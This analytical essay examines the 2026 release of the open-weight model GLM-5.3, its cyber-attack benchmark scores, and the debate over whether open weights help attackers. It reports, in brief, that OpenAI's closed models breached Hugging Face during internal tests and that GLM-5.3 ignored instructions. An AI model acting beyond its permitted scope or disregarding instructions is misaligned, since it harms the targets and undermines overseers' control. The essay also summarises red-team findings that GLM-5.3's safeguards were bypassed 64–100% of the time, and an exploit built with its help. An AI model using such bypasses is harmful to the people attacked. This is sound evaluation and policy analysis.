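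Z.ai had other reasons to wait. For two weeks, anyone who wanted the full model had to get it from Z.ai. Warning that a model is dangerous also attracts attention, as OpenAI's critics complained in 2019. The Trump administration also appeared to be considering rules for open models, so a Chinese developer would have wanted to look careful. But a company mainly interested in selling access would have waited longer than two weeks.

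### Brockman's warning

Brockman, now OpenAI's president, responded for the company on 17 August in *The Defender's Window*. He didn't name GLM-5.3, but he linked to its launch page and wrote that the newest open-weight model, due at the end of August, seemed "likely to significantly accelerate the threat landscape". He explained that OpenAI had begun that year to release its hacking capabilities only to trusted defenders, to give them an advantage over attackers. Other companies had since published open-weight models only a few months behind the frontier.

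Brockman was making the same head-start argument as Anthropic. He neither asked Z.ai to keep the weights private nor called on governments to intervene, so his post doesn't contradict OpenAI's signature on the July letter defending open weights. Most of the post is advice. He urged organisations to give their security teams an AI agent, work through their backlog of known flaws and let the agent draft repairs. He recommended OpenAI's products by name, though he said competitors' tools would also work. He also thought AI might eventually favour defenders, partly because models could learn to write much more secure code than people do.

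His main example was the attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI's own closed models had carried out. Brockman admitted that OpenAI had underestimated what those models could do outside a test. The Next Web's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI underestimated its own models’ cyber skills* reported that in July OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed that risk. This makes OpenAI a less convincing critic of other developers' precautions, but it has no bearing on whether GLM-5.3 was dangerous.

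Ten days later, OpenAI, Anthropic and more than 100 other companies warned in an open letter that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks on targets such as hospitals and water treatment plants. beSpacific's *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reproduces Axios' account of the letter.

### What the tests found

Several testers used Carnegie Mellon University's ExploitBench, which has 41 tasks, each based on a real flaw in V8, the software that runs websites' code inside Chrome. According to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the benchmark tracks how far a model gets, from crashing the program to the most serious outcome, running code of the attacker's choice. A model can earn a fairly good score without reaching that last stage.

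| Tester | Test | GLM-5.3 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | CyberGym: finding and confirming flaws | 84.5% | Mythos 5: 83.8%; GPT-5.6 Sol: 83.6% |
| Z.ai | ExploitBench: progress towards an exploit | 54.4% | Mythos 5: 78.0%; GPT-5.6 Sol: 76.5%; GLM-5.2: 24.4% |
| Z.ai | ExploitGym: attack tasks completed with a six-hour limit | 130 | Mythos 5: 247 |
| Anthropic | ExploitBench: exploits built in 410 attempts | 50 | Mythos Preview: 56 |
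| Irregular | 13 simulated attacks of several stages | 3 completed at least once | Best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model |

In Z.ai's own tests, GLM-5.3 matched the best closed models at finding flaws but was well behind them at exploiting them. Developers' own scores deserve some suspicion, but outside testers obtained similar results for two other models. Z.ai reported ExploitBench scores of 32.2% for Kimi K3 and 24.4% for GLM-5.2, and the British and American institutes had measured 32% and 24%. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing exploits, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

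Anthropic published its results on 29 September. Blanco's *GLM-5.3* (2026), an article for the web-hosting company Donweb, reports 50 successes for GLM-5.3 and 56 for Mythos Preview, or 12% and 14% of attempts. If the attempts were independent, chance alone would produce a gap that large about half the time, so the test can't show that Mythos Preview was better. Both rates are far below Z.ai's score of 54.4% for GLM-5.3 on the same benchmark, presumably because Anthropic counted only finished exploits while Z.ai gave credit for partial progress.

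In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) also tested the model's safeguards for Anthropic. Simple methods got past them between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests, but failed against Claude models with their safeguards switched on. CAISI had found that GLM-5.2 attempted every exploit task it was given, so the extra fortnight of work on safety controls doesn't seem to have achieved much. Weak refusals matter most on Z.ai's hosted service, because someone with the weights can remove even good ones. Le Fil IA reported that unrestricted versions were already circulating.

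Anthropic was assessing a competitor. It sells Claude partly on its safeguards and wants governments to test powerful open models before release, so a report that GLM-5.3 was dangerous and badly protected supported both its marketing and its policy position. The finding that GLM-5.3 nearly tied with Mythos Preview served Anthropic's commercial interests less well, because Anthropic had charged its partners $125 per million output tokens for Mythos Preview, while Z.ai charged $4.40 for GLM-5.3.

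CAISI, which does not sell models, published its own assessment on 17 September. Fasano and colleagues quote it as also ranking GLM-5.3 first among open-weight models for hacking ability. Le Fil IA adds that CAISI's tests confirmed Anthropic's conclusions more broadly, but Le Fil IA's report is a short automated summary and therefore weak evidence for the details.

Irregular's October results suggest some limits to GLM-5.3's abilities, since it never completed ten of the 13 scenarios. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reported that GLM-5.3 still trailed the leading models and that it repeatedly ignored instructions in separate tests. Writing an exploit is only one part of an attack, but an attacker with some skill could do the other parts themselves.

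Open models had improved very quickly. In July, the British and American institutes found that Kimi K3 did not reach the last stage on any of the 41 ExploitBench tasks, while the best closed models reached it on an average of 20. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* cited this as a sign that open models might be less dangerous than feared. Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3 made that reassurance out of date within about two months.

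### How much time defenders had

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures the capability lag by finding the closed model that performs about as well as a given open one and counting the months between their releases. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the lag in hacking ability at 4 to 7 months for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, shorter than the 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025.

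The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks, ranging from those a technically minded beginner could solve to those that need an expert. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6, released four months before it, which agrees with CAISI's finding. The higher figure comes from AISI's 32-step simulated network takeover, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, released almost seven months before it. AISI considers this weaker evidence because it has fewer exercises of this kind.

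The simulated networks had no one defending them, so good performance there doesn't mean a model could break into a well-protected company. However, AISI made no special effort to maximize the open models' performance and thought it had slightly underestimated them. The open models were also cheaper, with one full run of a network exercise costing about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with $85 with either Opus model. In June, *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (Axios, 2026) had reported that security researchers were worried about this fall in cost.

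AISI cautioned that its figures didn't predict whether open models would soon match the jump in ability that Mythos Preview had brought. GLM-5.3 nearly matched it in exploit writing. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, and Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights in late August, a little under five months later. Epoch AI had estimated that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend, so an open model that stayed four to seven months behind the trend would have needed 11 to 14 months to catch up. This comparison is rough, because Epoch AI's estimate had a wide range and Z.ai had trained GLM-5.3 specifically on security work, but it suggests that defenders had much less time than they would have expected from past experience.

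It was also less than Anthropic had expected in June, when it forecast that many other companies would catch up no earlier than December. That forecast may still prove right, since one open-weight model doesn't mean that many companies have caught up, but an attacker needs only one such model.

Few defenders had the full 20 weeks. The first Project Glasswing partners did, but the 150 organisations that joined on 2 June had about 12. Business customers could order scans by Mythos 5 from 21 August, about a week before the weights came out. Security professionals outside these groups couldn't apply to Anthropic's verification programme until October, when GLM-5.3 had been available for more than a month.

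Defenders also used that time unevenly. Around the time of Z.ai's release, most of the open-source flaws in Anthropic's public ledger were not marked as fixed, so attackers got a comparable tool while many of those flaws were probably still open.

Fasano and colleagues wrote of models like Mythos Preview that "those models have now arrived". By Anthropic's own account, then, the head start was over and could no longer justify keeping Mythos Preview's weights private. Anthropic could still argue that its model was better at judging which flaws mattered, or that a second open model would make attacks cheaper, but those would be new and weaker reasons.

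### Whether the predicted attacks came

After Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, criticised calls to restrict open models, although Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* concedes that the danger to computer systems was "far more tangible" than the biological risks people had feared from GPT-4. On 6 October, he went further and argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had leaked in April. GLM-5.3 was about as capable, its weights had been public for more than a month, and little seemed to have changed. He expected more security incidents, but "more like an acceleration than a step change in risk". Blanco likewise found no serious attack publicly attributed to GLM-5.3 by that date.

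Lambert's comparison is incomplete because a leak in April would have given attackers the tool before defenders had repaired anything, while GLM-5.3 arrived after almost five months of repairs. A quiet September could also mean that Project Glasswing had worked. But the slow repairs to open-source software support Lambert's comparison, because they suggest that much of the internet was nearly as exposed in August as in April.

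A month is also a short time to judge by, because attackers have to learn to use a new model and victims often discover a break-in long afterwards. The public record is also biased toward misuse of hosted models. Hosts can report the misuse they see, as Anthropic did with Claude Code in 2025, but nobody keeps such a record for a downloaded model. Investigators have to identify the model from traces on the victim's machines, if they can identify it at all.

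Events soon made Lambert less confident. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026), published on 30 October, describes a wave of critical flaws in widely used software, which people were calling "Black October", and a rise in reported hacks. Lambert largely stood by his argument but was "nervous about it", and he admitted that he wasn't a security expert. He was no longer sure that "fine" was the right word for a period of expensive, hurried repairs across the software industry, though he still believed that people would manage.

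He also looked up what others had predicted. Anthropic wrote in April that the consequences of such abilities spreading "could be severe". The podcaster Rob Wiblin said it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals got hold of Mythos, and Zvi Mowshowitz predicted chaos. A costly autumn for security teams would bear out Anthropic's wording but not Wiblin's.

Lambert discussed a study by Epoch AI of open models and the patch gap, the period in which attackers can still use a flaw because the fix hasn't reached everyone. Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to look for flaws and combine them into an attack. The result was a website that could take files from the computer of any Firefox user who visited it. This is good evidence that the model can help produce something harmful outside a benchmark. Lambert pointed out that the exploit is only one step, since a criminal would still have to put such a site online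 and get people to visit it.

By the end of November, the list of incidents was long. *Cybersecurity Monday* (Nanos, Cloutier and colleagues, 2026) mentions the loss of $6.34 billion in assets at the cryptocurrency exchange Binance and breaches at the password manager 1Password and the US Air Force's cloud service, but doesn't name a model in connection with any of them. It also includes flights grounded by a router upgrade, so its list is better evidence of a bad few weeks for computer systems than of attacks by AI. Lambert had warned against reading much into cryptocurrency thefts, which were common long before capable AI.

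Government agencies were more specific. On 24 November, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said that attacks by people using AI agents had risen markedly since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). Some attackers used cheap open models and others bought access to models from illicit resellers. The centre saw faster, cheaper and more persistent attacks but no new kinds, and thought that good ordinary security would have stopped nearly all of them. On 5 December, the FBI warned of AI-enabled campaigns that had targeted critical infrastructure in many countries since at least October, according to Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks...* (2026).

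| Event in 2026 | AI involved | Link to open weights |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach, July | OpenAI's closed models, during internal tests | None |
| Attack on Taiwan's government, reported in August | "Open-source AI agents", according to the security company Dream | Possible, but open-source agent software can also run on a hosted model |
| Critical flaws disclosed in October | Apparently not identified | Unknown |
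| Binance theft, October | Apparently not identified | Unknown |
| Rise in attacks on British organisations and others since September | Open models and resold access | Real, but of unknown size |

Only the last case clearly involves open models after GLM-5.3's release, and the agency doesn't single out GLM-5.3 in its account. Kimi K3's weights had been public since July, and DeepSeek's models were much cheaper. The timing fits the prediction that releasing capable weights would help attackers, but agent software also improved that autumn, among other changes.

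The resold access is a problem for the misuse argument, which assumes that a host can stop much of the harm. When an attacker goes through a reseller, the developer sees only the reseller's account and may ban it without learning who the attacker was. The developer can still block dangerous requests whoever sends them, which Z.ai cannot do for a downloaded copy of GLM-5.3. Hosting therefore probably reduces misuse without preventing all of it.

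The British agency described something closer to Lambert's acceleration than to Wiblin's disaster. That is still serious, since an old kind of attack harms a poorly secured hospital as much as a new one does. The agency's account also leaves open what a stronger open model would do. Scott Alexander argued on Astral Codex Ten that governments can wait and see with criminal hacking, unlike with an AI takeover, because the damage would be visible and limited at first. His argument works for deciding whether to restrict the next model, but it is too late to restrict GLM-5.3, whose weights are already public.
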